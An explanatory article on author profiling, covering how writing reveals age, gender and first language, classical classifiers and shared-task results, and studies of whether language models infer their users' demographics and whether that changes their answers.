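# How language models infer users' demographics from their writing, and why it matters for alignment

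## What a text can reveal about its writer, and what a language model computes

Author profiling means predicting a writer's traits, such as age, gender or first language, from text alone. For years, researchers did this by counting words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it too, although nobody built them to. People now write to these chatbots about their work, health and families. Whether a chatbot estimates its user's traits, and whether that estimate changes its answers, is therefore a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

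Here is an invented message to a chatbot:

> hi, my daughter starts reception in september and i do nights at the hospital. can you explain me how works the child benefit, my husband say we earn too much??

A careful reader can infer a lot from these thirty words. "Reception" is the first school year in England and Wales, and Child Benefit is a British payment, so the writer probably lives in Britain. Children start reception at four, so the writer is more likely to be in their thirties than in their teens or sixties. "Nights at the hospital" suggests a nurse, a porter or a doctor. "My husband" makes it likely, though not certain, that the writer is a woman. "Explain me how works" follows the word order of Spanish, French or Italian, and the missing "s" in "my husband say" also fits someone who learned English later in life. The lowercase letters and doubled question mark are very weak evidence,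 since anyone in a hurry types like that.

Here, a trait is a lasting fact about the writer, and a cue is any feature of a text that makes a trait more or less likely. Cues can be topical, based on what the writer says (the school, the night shifts), or stylistic, based on how the writer says it (the word order). When the writer states a trait outright, as in "I am a woman", that is explicit disclosure rather than a cue. The writer above discloses having a daughter and a husband, but a reader has to infer the writer's age, gender, country and first language.

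The distinction between topic and style comes from older work on profiling. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues found that "boyfriend" and "mom" were more typical of women's blogs, and "software" and "game" of men's. In style, women used more pronouns, and men used more determiners and prepositions. The researchers analyzed topic and style separately because topical cues may reflect the setting in which a text was written rather than the writer. In their collection of essays by learners of English, content words predicted first language better than style did, but the students wrote on assigned topics, and the instructions may have differed between countries.

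Style and topic are hard to separate in practice. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) sets out the division researchers usually make, in which function words ("the", "of", "although") carry style and content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives) carry topic. But the use of function words also depends partly on topic. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites a Greek study in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic.

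### Four claims

Discussions of this subject tend to run together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. The text contains a cue to the trait.
2. A model can guess the trait when someone asks it to.
3. The model holds an estimate of the trait when nobody has asked.
4. The estimate changes the answer.

A text can contain a cue that a model fails to use. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) estimated bloggers' ages in two ways with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. First they fitted a simple linear predictor to the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. Its estimates correlated with the real ages at 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Then they gave the bloggers' writing to the chat version of the model and asked it for their ages, which produced a correlation of 0.145. The comparison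 favors the linear predictor, which had learned from bloggers of known age, while the chat version got no examples. Still, the blogs contained cues to age that the chat version did not use well.

A good guess on request does not show that the model had an estimate before it was asked. Chat models process text from left to right, and what they compute at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. If the question "Is the author male or female?" comes after the text, the model may not start estimating the author's gender until it reaches the question. A refusal does not show that the model lacks an estimate, either. As the forum post *Truesight* points out, training may have taught a chatbot that announcing people's demographics is rude, so it may decline to answer even when its internal numbers contain an estimate.

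A model may also compute an estimate of the user that has no effect on its answer. For example, an estimate of the user's age should make no difference to how many kilometres the model says there are in five miles. Answers can change without any estimate of the user, too. The word "reception" may make a reply more likely to follow British rules because those rules appear near that word in the training text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, found that the quality of answers to objective questions varied with identity cues in the prompt, even though the model encoded the relevant facts equally well for every identity. This is good evidence that cues change answers. To show that they do so through an estimate of the user, an experimenter would have to change the estimate while keeping the words the same.

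### From predicting text to answering users

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. *Language Models* (2023) is a good lay guide to this process. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of books, websites and forum threads, and adjust its settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. They often measure success by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

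Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as feeding the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjusting the model so that the Assistant's replies improve.

A language model turns the incoming text into the outgoing probabilities through a stack of layers, each a stage of calculation. Every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The small research models trained for *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) have 12 layers, each producing 768 numbers per token. Commercial models are far larger.

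A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the common view that a trained model encodes features of its input as directions in that space. A text's score along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the direction. If a layer had only two numbers per token and the direction (0.6, 0.8) ran from younger writers to older ones, a text with activations (3, 1) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A text with activations (1, 4) would score 3.8, which would indicate an older writer. Researchers find such directions by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on activations from texts whose writers' traits they know.

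Gender is the textbook case of a concept represented as a direction. Subtracting the numbers for "women" from those for "men" gives a result close to "king" minus "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats from work on word representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that a claim about a direction, such as "the gender direction", is well defined only for a particular model, place inside it, definition of the feature and dataset.

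### Why prediction should reward inferring the author

Different people continue the same words differently, so a model that can tell who is writing should predict the next token better. Let *a* stand for a kind of author. Then

p(next token | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next token | text, a)

Suppose a text's author is either a teenager or a person in their thirties, and that teenagers continue "tomorrow i have" with "school" 10% of the time and people in their thirties 2% of the time. With no evidence about which group the author belongs to, a model should give "school" a probability of 6%. If "haha" and "bored" earlier in the text raise the chance that the author is a teenager to 90%, the probability of "school" should rise to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. Pre-training rewards this higher estimate whenever the next word is "school".

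The equation defines the best prediction, but a model could make that prediction without computing p(a | text) as a separate quantity, so only experiments can show whether models do compute it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another, and one third believed both. He trained a small network on 10,000 ten-statement articles with no author labels. A linear classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. So the network represented the type of author, and its output depended on that representation. Andreas adds that real models infer authors much less cleanly.

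Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran a more exacting test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on sequences from an artificial source that moves between hidden states as it emits symbols. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol, by multiplying the old probabilities by the chance of each state emitting that symbol and leading to each possible next state, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The team could calculate these ideal probabilities exactly, and they found that a linear map recovered them from the network's activations. The pattern vanished when they shuffled which probabilities were paired with which sequences. With a second source, the network distinguished between states that gave the same chances for the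 next symbol but different chances for later ones.

Higuchi and colleagues tested how labels affect this inference. They generated text from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models without naming the grammar, while for others about half of the training texts named it. After five tokens, the models trained without labels had inferred much about which grammar was in use, whereas models trained with detailed labels were near chance. A network seems to learn to infer the source when nothing else supplies it, which is roughly the situation of a model given forum posts by strangers. Naming the grammar at test time also substantially reduced the label-trained models' prediction error, as it should if the argument is right.

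All of that is synthetic. For human writing, *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) trained a small model on posts by about 100,000 social media users and let it draw on each person's earlier posts. Its perplexity was 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a similar model trained on the same posts one at a time. Earlier posts carry information about who the writer is, but they also provide running topics, names and more text, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

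*Truesight* goes further and calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of what comes next. The post gives no measurements to support this, and the topic or the previous sentence may well matter more. The argument also covers anything about an author that helps prediction, and demographics may be a minor part of that. The forum post *Language Models Model Us*, which otherwise endorses the argument, predicts that a writer's moral and political beliefs shape text far more than age or gender does.

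### What the argument leaves open about chat users

A chat model reads text that its user wrote, but the fine-tuning stage of post-training usually doesn't directly reward it for predicting that text. Developers usually count the training error only on tokens in the Assistant's replies, a practice that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Inferring the user's traits still helps the model when the right reply depends on them, as when a child and a physics student both ask about gravity.

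In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well models predict what real users type to ChatGPT. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 26.2 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, 98.3 for the base model, and 5.6 for a model they trained on users' turns. Because the base model did worse than the chat version, these results don't show that post-training removed an earlier skill. Predicting a user's next message is also a different task from estimating the user's age.

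Some evidence suggests that what a model learned about authors survives post-training. Marks and colleagues review evidence that post-trained models largely reuse the internal features of their base models, though the reused features may just be the easiest to detect with current tools. *Language Models Model Us* raises the opposite possibility, that post-training creates a special role for "the user", about whom the model draws different inferences than about authors in general. The argument from prediction is not enough to determine which is right.

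### Accuracy against the base rate

The percentage of correct guesses about a trait means little without the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. Suppose that 1,000 people write to a chatbot and 900 of them are native speakers of English. A program that always answers "native" is right 90% of the time. A model that reads the messages flags 230 writers as non-native, including 80 of the 100 non-native speakers and 150 native speakers. It classifies 830 people correctly (80 non-native and 750 native speakers), or 83%, less than the program's 90%. The model has still picked up a real signal, because 35% of the people it flagged are non-native, compared with 10% of the whole group.

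*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on essays from real dating profiles. The model guessed gender correctly for 86% of writers, compared with 50.4% for always guessing the more common gender. It guessed sexual orientation correctly for 67%, compared with 93% for always guessing "straight". The post also gives Brier scores, which measure how far the stated probabilities are from the truth, from 0 at best to 2 at worst. On orientation the model scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 from using only the population shares as probabilities. After a statistical correction for the model's misplaced confidence, its score improved to 0.18, so its predictions contained information about orientation that wasn't apparent from its raw accuracy.

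A given accuracy also means more when there are more possible answers. Argamon and colleagues used style alone to identify a writer's first language from among five, and were right 65.1% of the time, where a constant guess would have scored 20%. They were right 65.7% of the time about whether a writer's neuroticism was high or low, where a constant guess would have scored 50%.

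## Author profiling: age, gender and other traits from short texts

Twenty years before ChatGPT, researchers were guessing writers' gender with word counts and a simple formula. Such a profiler uses only the text and the examples it trained on, so its successes are direct evidence for the first of the four claims, that the text contains cues.

### How a classical profiler works

In 2002, Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, followed four steps that most later studies share:

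1. They collected texts by authors of known gender. These were 566 books and articles from the British National Corpus, averaging about 34,000 words. Each genre had as many texts by women as by men, so the program couldn't score well just by learning that one gender wrote more of the science books.
2. They turned each text into a list of numbers, called features. The features were the frequencies of 405 function words and of 676 parts of speech and short sequences of them, such as preposition, article, noun ("above the table").
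3. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A total above the threshold means "woman". Training goes through the texts one at a time, and after each wrong answer it changes the weights, most of all for the features that are prominent in that text.
4. They tested the classifier on texts it had not seen. They split the collection into 56 groups of about ten, trained on all but one group, tested on that one, and repeated this until every group had had its turn.

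The last step is essential because, with 1,081 weights and only 566 texts, a classifier can sort its training texts perfectly and still fail on new ones.

The classifier was right 77.3% of the time, where always guessing the same gender would have scored 50%. Separate classifiers for fiction and nonfiction, each cut down to 16 features, were still right 76.8% and 79.1% of the time. Women wrote 56 of the 58 documents that used "the" fewer than 408 times and "herself" more than 5 times per 10,000 words.

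In fiction, the words that consistently remained after the cuts were "a", "the" and "as" for men and "she", "for", "with" and "not" for women. "She" counts as a function word, and so as a marker of style, but it is probably at least partly a cue to topic too. Women's fiction used it about twice as often as men's (139 times per 10,000 words against 67), presumably because women wrote more about female characters.

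Other profilers use character n-grams or word lists. Character n-grams are runs of *n* characters, so "love" contains the 3-grams "lov" and "ove". They capture spelling habits and emoticons, and they work in languages that don't put spaces between words. Word lists group words by meaning. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, for which human judges sorted common words into categories such as family, work and the body. A program then counts how often a writer uses words from each category.

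### How weak cues add up

Few words are good evidence of anything on their own, and profilers work by combining many of them. Suppose that a text is equally likely to be by a woman or a man, so the odds are 1 to 1. The text contains a cue that is 1.5 times as likely in women's writing as in men's. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by 1.5, which gives 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the writer is a woman. If the text contains five such cues, and they are independent, the odds become

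1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or 88%.

It is realistic for a single word to change the odds that a writer is a woman by a factor of 1.5. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) listed the most informative features in the tweets of a large group of users, 55% of whom were women. Among users whose tweets contained "my", about 64% were women, which raises the odds by a factor of about 1.4. For "cute", the share was 83%, a factor of nearly 4.

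A linear classifier can do the same calculation by adding instead of multiplying. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, and five of these add up to about 2.03, the logarithm of 7.6. So if each weight is the logarithm of a cue's factor, the classifier's total is the logarithm of the odds.

This multiplication only works if the cues are independent, meaning that among women, and likewise among men, having one cue doesn't make another more likely. Real cues are rarely independent. The features that Burger and colleagues list include "haha", "hah", "aha" and "ahah", and a single laugh can produce all four. If five cues are really one cue counted five times, the correct odds are still 1.5 to 1, or 60%, but multiplying gives 88%. If the cues partly overlap, so that each one after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the odds are about 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

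Naive Bayes, a common method, multiplies the factors as though the cues were independent. In an early trial on tweets, Burger and colleagues got 67.0% accuracy from it and 74.0% from Winnow, a method that learns the weights together and can divide them among overlapping features. Koppel and colleagues found a wider gap. Their version of Winnow scored 79.5% on fiction and 82.6% on nonfiction, while naive Bayes scored 64.4% and 60.9%. They attribute the gap to dependencies between features, though the methods also differ in other ways.

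The probability that a writer is a woman also depends on the starting odds. On a forum where one writer in five is a woman, those odds are 1 to 4, and the same five independent cues raise them only to 1.9 to 1, or 65%. A profiler trained on equal numbers of women and men would still estimate 88%.

### From books to blogs, tweets and Facebook

Social media gave researchers shorter and more casual texts, from far more people. Schler and colleagues gathered over 71,000 blogs and identified the blogger's gender about 80% of the time and age group about 75% of the time, according to *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014). The age groups were 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. The gaps between them make the task easier because it doesn't require telling a 22-year-old from a 23-year-old.

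Burger and colleagues wanted more Twitter users than anyone could label by hand, so they found users who linked to a blog and took their gender from the blog's profile page. This gave them about 184,000 people, with an average of 22 tweets each. The labels seem accurate. In a sample of 1,000 users, 136 had revealed their gender both on Twitter and on the blog, and the two always matched. The features were single words, pairs of words and character n-grams of up to five characters.

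From tweets alone, the classifier correctly identified the gender of 74.5% of held-out users, compared with 54.3% for always guessing "female". Adding the user's screen name, full name and self-description raised accuracy to 91.8%. The full name alone gave 89%, so most of the gain came from first names. People paid to guess from the same tweets were right 68.7% of the time on average, and fewer than 5% of those who judged at least 100 users beat the classifier.

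Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, aimed instead to find out how groups differ. About 75,000 volunteers took personality tests and shared 15.4 million Facebook messages. The researchers took their vocabulary from the messages rather than from an existing word list: 24,530 words and phrases, plus 500 topics that a program found by grouping words that occur together. This open vocabulary predicted traits better than the word categories of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. It also revealed patterns that someone writing a word list would be unlikely to anticipate. For example, introverts wrote more about anime and manga, and emotionally stable people wrote more about basketball, church and meetings.

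Schwartz and colleagues tested each word separately because the weights in a classifier are a poor guide to how groups differ. When two words overlap heavily, training may give one of them little weight even if it is strongly associated with the trait. Even a correct association is easy to misread. In Burger and colleagues' data, "http" was a cue for men. On a quick inspection, this seemed to be because women left "http" off the front of their links, not because men shared more links.

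These studies used different people and different labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable. PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, addresses this by running every team's software on the same hidden test set. In 2014, ten teams tried to predict writers' gender and age in four genres. Half of the writers in each genre were women, so guessing the same gender every time would score 50%. The five age bands ran from 18–24 to 65 and over. The table gives the best scores for English.

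| Genre | Writers tested | Best score, gender | Best score, age | Share in the commonest age band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 3,376 | 54% | 37% | 29% |
| Blogs | 78 | 68% | 46% | 41% |
| Twitter | 154 | 73% | 51% | 38% |
| Hotel reviews | 1,642 | 73% | 35% | 24% |

These scores are well below the 80% that earlier work reported for blogs. They are also slightly inflated, since each is the best of up to ten attempts. With only 78 bloggers, the blog scores could easily be off by ten points. On social media, the best system was barely better than chance at gender, although the top score on Spanish posts was 68%. Spanish grammar may explain this, because a woman writes "estoy cansada" ("I am tired") where a man writes "estoy cansado". On Twitter, though, the best score was lower for Spanish than for English. Plain word counts and short phrases did as well as almost anything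 more elaborate.

### Shorter texts and unfamiliar genres

Accuracy falls as texts get shorter, but less than one might expect. Burger and colleagues' accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 66.5% when they used one tweet per person instead of all of that person's tweets. Tweets were then limited to 140 characters, about the length of a brief question to a chatbot. Rangel and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Zhang that reached 72.1% accuracy on blog-post snippets of only 15 tokens.

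Gender predictions become more accurate with more text from each person. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, counted the 10,000 most common words in the tweets of 14,464 Americans and identified gender with 88.0% accuracy. They had about 640 tweets per person, nearly thirty times as many as Burger and colleagues. They also chose active users with common first names, which may have made the task easier. When they limited the number of words per person, accuracy fell toward 56%, the share of men in the group. Accuracy was still rising with more text at 1,000 words per person.

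But accuracy doesn't depend only on length. In the PAN task, the best system correctly identified the gender of 73% of the hotel reviewers, who had written 1.3 reviews each on average. Accuracy was only 77.3% on Koppel and colleagues' full set of books and articles, at 34,000 words each.

A change of genre can reduce accuracy much more. When Koppel and colleagues trained their classifier on fiction and tested it on nonfiction, or the reverse, accuracy was barely above 50%, probably because word frequencies also depend on genre. In fiction, women used "the" 418 times per 10,000 words and men 520 times, so a cutoff of 470 would separate many of them. In nonfiction, the figures were 614 for women and 611 for men, so the same cutoff would label nearly everyone a man. Relying on "she" would lead to the same error, because both women and men use it much less in nonfiction. Fiction and nonfiction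 differ more than women's and men's writing do, and the same features distinguished the two genres with 98% accuracy.

The 2016 PAN task focused on profiling across genres. Twenty-two teams trained their software on tweets and had to apply it to other kinds of text. In *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) report that in a first round on English social media posts, the best system identified gender correctly 55.8% of the time. Most systems did worse than random guessing, which scored 54.0%.

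These low scores probably have more to do with the posts themselves than with the switch from Twitter. The posts came from the 2014 test set, on which systems trained on social media had managed only 54%. For age, the best score was 32.2%, excluding a system that its team later withdrew, compared with 36.5% in 2014. With 348 writers, chance could account for that difference. Koppel and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence that profilers fail to transfer, because the same method worked well within each genre.

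### Do profilers learn gender or stereotypes?

Critics from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, object that a gender classifier learns which topics, settings and habits happen to be more common among women or men, and treats these as signs of gender, rather than learning how women and men write. Bamman and colleagues cite a study of blogs by Herring and Paolillo, in which women and men seemed to use some classes of words, such as pronouns, at different rates. But women wrote more diaries and men wrote more blogs that commented on links, and the differences disappeared within each type of blog.

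Bamman and colleagues tested the objection on their own data. They had a program group the Twitter users by vocabulary, without using gender. Most groups were mainly female or mainly male, so vocabulary and gender are connected. But several groups reversed the overall differences between men and women. Women overall used more nonstandard words, such as "lol" and "yayyy", than men. Yet members of the most female group, which was 90% women and used many words about recipes, fabric and blogging, used fewer pronounceable nonstandard words than the average man. Men overall swore more than women, but members of a mostly male group that tweeted about software swore less than the average woman.

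Names of people, teams and products followed a similar pattern. Men used about 30% more of them than women did overall, but women in the groups devoted to sports, politics and technology used them at about the same rate as those groups as a whole, which was well above the male average. The obvious explanation is that people who talk about basketball mention players, and more men talk about basketball.

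Many people don't write like the average for their gender. Bamman and colleagues count 1,242 men in mostly female groups and 1,052 women in mostly male ones. The tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most female had Twitter contacts who were 77% female, compared with 40% for the tenth it rated least female. The researchers suggest that people adapt their language to their audience, so the classifier may partly be detecting whom someone is talking to.

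*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) tested the same idea with human judges. Visitors to a Dutch website saw 20 to 40 tweets by one person and guessed the person's gender and age. They made about 42,000 guesses on 200 people. The majority guessed gender correctly for 84% of the people, so 16% wrote in a way that most visitors associated with the other gender. One was a 16-year-old boy who wrote "loveyou ;D" and put hearts in his tweets. Of the 181 visitors who judged him, 77% thought he was a girl. His account showed that he talked mostly with female friends.

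A linear classifier was right 69% of the time in the same test, about as often as the average player (71%). Its scores tended to rise with the share of players who guessed "male" (a correlation of 0.584), even though it was trained only on people's recorded sex. So the classifier had learned much the same associations as the players. For 10.5% of the people, both the classifier and most players were wrong.

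The players' average guess of a person's age was off by 4.8 years, and the classifier's estimate by 6.1. Players underestimated the ages of people in their late twenties and older, and the error grew with age. Nguyen and colleagues link this to research finding that people between 30 and 55 use the most standard language, because of pressure to conform at work. If a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old write in much the same way, a profiler has little evidence to tell them apart.

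Gender prediction can work despite these criticisms. Bamman and colleagues report 88% accuracy as well as the groups that reverse the averages, and they accept that a simple classifier may be adequate if the goal is only to predict. Nguyen and colleagues likewise say that the models are effective for most people. A purely topical cue can still raise the odds that a writer is a woman, as "my husband" does. But the critics are right that a list of predictive words doesn't describe how women write, let alone how a particular woman writes.

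More text tends to correct a classifier's random errors. But if a man's vocabulary resembles that of most women in the training data, more of his writing may only make the classifier more confident that he is a woman. A classifier with 88% accuracy can therefore be consistently wrong about some people. Published scores may understate how many, because some datasets contain mainly people who fit the usual gender patterns. One early Twitter study, for example, found its users through their links to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products.

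### Reddit comments

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) analyzed over a million Reddit comments whose writers had stated their gender, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. They used a small neural network, rather than word counts, to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained simple linear classifiers and decision trees on these lists.

They measured success by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. For women, for example, F1 combines the share of comments labeled "woman" that women wrote with the share of women's comments that the classifier labeled "woman". The average improvement in macro-F1 over a constant guess was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for being American, 0.242 for being under 25, and between 0.204 and 0.226 for four personality traits.

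These figures sound larger than they are. With equal numbers of women and men, always guessing "woman" gives an F1 of 0.67 for women and 0 for men, so the macro-F1 is 0.33. An improvement of 0.254 brings it to 0.59, or roughly 59% accuracy. The signal is real but weaker than the one Burger and colleagues got from a single tweet.

Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait and ran the full analysis only on those, so their averages look better than they would across all of Reddit. They also don't say whether comments by the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. If they could, the classifiers may partly have recognized individuals. Burger and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all of a user's tweets in the same set.

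The results varied widely between forums. Gender was hard to predict even in forums about feminism, and personality was hard to predict even in one about a personality type. Forums about personal finance were among the most revealing. The researchers attribute this to people describing their circumstances there, sometimes in phrases like "I'm a single male", so some of the improvement comes from explicit disclosure.

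## Native-language identification: how a first language shows in English writing

Native-language identification means predicting a writer's first language from text in a second one. Programs can identify a learner's first language much more reliably than a writer's age or gender. On exam essays, the best systems pick the right language out of nine or eleven more than 90% of the time, but short chat messages are harder to classify.

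### How a first language carries over

People who learn a language bring habits from the one they already speak, which linguists call cross-linguistic transfer. It affects articles, prepositions, word order, vocabulary and spelling. Take this invented sentence:

> I am agree that is important for a profesional nurse to be sensible, but it depends of the patient.

| Cue | First languages it favors | Reason |
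|---|---|---|
| "I am agree" | Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian | They can express agreement with "to be", as in Spanish "estoy de acuerdo" |
| "that is important", without "it" | Spanish, Portuguese, Italian | They can leave out the subject pronoun, while French and German need one |
| "sensible" for "sensitive" | Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German | Their words for "sensitive" look like "sensible" |
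| "depends of" | Spanish, Portuguese, French | They use "de", which often means "of", where Italian uses "da" ("from") |
| "profesional" | Spanish | The Spanish word has a single "s" in the middle |

"Sensible" is a false cognate here, a word that resembles one in another language but differs in meaning.

Only Spanish fits all five cues, but none of them rules out the other languages. A Portuguese speaker could write the same sentence with one spelling mistake. German speakers may also write "depends of", since "von" can mean "of" or "from". Many native English speakers misspell "professional". "Sensible" may not be a mistake, since the writer could mean that patients want nurses with good sense.

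A second invented sentence has different errors:

> Yesterday I go to library and borrow three book about history.

The missing "the" before "library" suggests a first language with no such word, such as Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Turkish. "Three book" makes Russian less likely, because Russian nouns change form after a number. "I go" for a past event makes all of these less likely except Chinese, the only one without a past tense. But Vietnamese and Thai also fit all three cues, and beginners of every background drop English endings. "Chinese" is therefore a good guess only if few of the possible writers speak Vietnamese or Thai.

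Word order also carries over, as in "how works the child benefit" in the message at the start. A first language can also show in correct English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied abstracts of language technology papers, which are mostly written in correct English. In papers published up to 2015, Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors used "a", "an" and "the" less often than others did, while French, German and Italian authors tended to use more subordinate clauses.

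### From learner essays to competitions

*Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors* (Koppel, Schler and Zigdon, 2005) showed that a classifier could identify writers' first languages from habits in their English. The study used 258 essays by native speakers of each of five languages: Bulgarian, Czech, French, Russian and Spanish. The classifier used 1,035 features, made up of 400 function words, 200 letter sequences, 250 rare pairs of parts of speech and 185 types of error. It was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the same language.

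The essays came from a collection that was not designed for native-language identification. Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill (2013) point out in *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task* that topics were unevenly spread across the language groups, and that some characters appeared only in essays by speakers of certain languages. A classifier could use either flaw to identify a writer's first language without detecting its influence on their English.

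TOEFL11, a newer collection, was meant to fix this. It contains 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, an exam for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. The essays average 348 words, and each answers one of eight set questions. The designers spread the questions across the languages as evenly as they could, but on one question the training set still has 113 essays by Arabic speakers and only 12 by Italian speakers.

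In 2013, 29 teams competed to identify the writer's first language in 1,100 test essays, 100 per language. The best system scored 83.6%, while always guessing the same language would score 9.1%. It used a linear classifier on short sequences of words, dictionary forms and parts of speech. A team that used only sequences of characters came third, with 82.7%. Just three teams had separate features for spelling errors, perhaps because character sequences already capture many of them. For instance, the misspelling "profesional" contains "fesi", which does not appear in "professional".

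A second competition in 2017 used a new set of test essays. *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task* (Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues, 2017) gives the best score on essays as 88.2%. The winning system guessed the writer's first language from each sentence, then passed those guesses to a second classifier along with features of the whole essay. A simpler system, a linear classifier on sequences of one to nine characters, did almost as well at 87.6%. The best systems scored 93.2% when they also had 45 seconds of the same person's speech, but much of that gain came from the sound of the voice.

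These scores depend on training essays that closely resemble the test essays. In one contest of the 2013 competition, teams could train on anything except TOEFL11, and the best score fell to 56.5%. For Hindi and Telugu, the teams had to use substitutes such as tweets, news articles and machine-translated blogs, and the best system did especially badly on those two languages. Most teams also had less training data than in the main contest, so the change of source explains only part of the fall. Utami and Sasano cite Stehwien and Padó, who similarly found that classifiers trained on learners' essays did poorly on scientific papers.

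### Language models without training examples

In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) gave the TOEFL11 test essays to two OpenAI models. They told the models to act as forensic linguistics experts and choose each writer's first language from the eleven in the dataset, but showed them no labeled essays. GPT-3.5 was right 74.0% of the time and GPT-4 91.7%. GPT-4 beat every earlier system, including those trained on thousands of TOEFL11 essays.

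GPT-4 most often confused Hindi with Telugu. The two languages are unrelated, but their speakers learn similar English in India, so a profiler is partly detecting where people learned English rather than their first language. When Zhang and Salle let the models name any language, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 86.7%. GPT-3.5 attributed 126 of the 1,100 essays to native English speakers, but Hindi or Telugu speakers wrote 97 of those.

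Zhang and Salle also asked GPT-4 to justify its answers. Many justifications described plausible transfer. GPT-4 linked "Is important understand" to the Italian "È importante capire", and missing articles to Chinese. It also linked "related with" to Spanish, which uses "con" ("with") there, but wrongly added that "con" also translates "to". Other justifications made no sense. GPT-4 treated "my fist job", an obvious typo for "first", as a sign of how Spanish orders adjectives. It attributed "affort" for "effort" to an Arabic speaker's confusion of "v" and "f", though neither word contains a "v". A correct answer can therefore come with a false explanation, and the experiment doesn't show whether even the plausible explanations describe how GPT-4 reached its answers.

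Without training for the task, small open models did much worse. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) tested five on the same essays, and they scored between 13.6% and 56.8%. Google's Gemma 7B, the weakest, answered "French" most of the time. After training on labeled TOEFL11 essays, it scored 90.3%. Ng and Markov suspect that commercial models may have seen the test essays before, but Zhang and Salle think this is unlikely because the essays are not freely available online.

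More recent results make leakage a poor explanation for the high scores. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, used Write & Improve, a collection of learners' texts that became public only after the release of the Llama models they tested. They also masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. Instead of asking the model for an answer, they put a sentence such as "An English learner whose first language is Spanish wrote the following text" before each essay and measured how well the model then predicted the essay's words. They repeated this for nine languages and chose the one with the highest score:

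score(language) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | language, earlier tokens)

Suppose that, after "it depends", the model gives "of" a probability of 2% when the sentence names Spanish and 0.5% when it names German. That word favors Spanish over German by a factor of four, and the sum combines such factors over the essay. With Llama 3.1 70B, the method was right 92.0% of the time on Write & Improve and 96.0% on nine of the TOEFL11 languages.

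The method, in which the researchers supplied each candidate language, beat asking the model directly in every comparison. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, asking directly was only about half as accurate. So the model had learned how speakers of different languages write English, but it could not use much of that knowledge when asked for a label. Because the researchers supplied the candidate languages, the experiment doesn't show that Llama estimates a writer's first language unasked.

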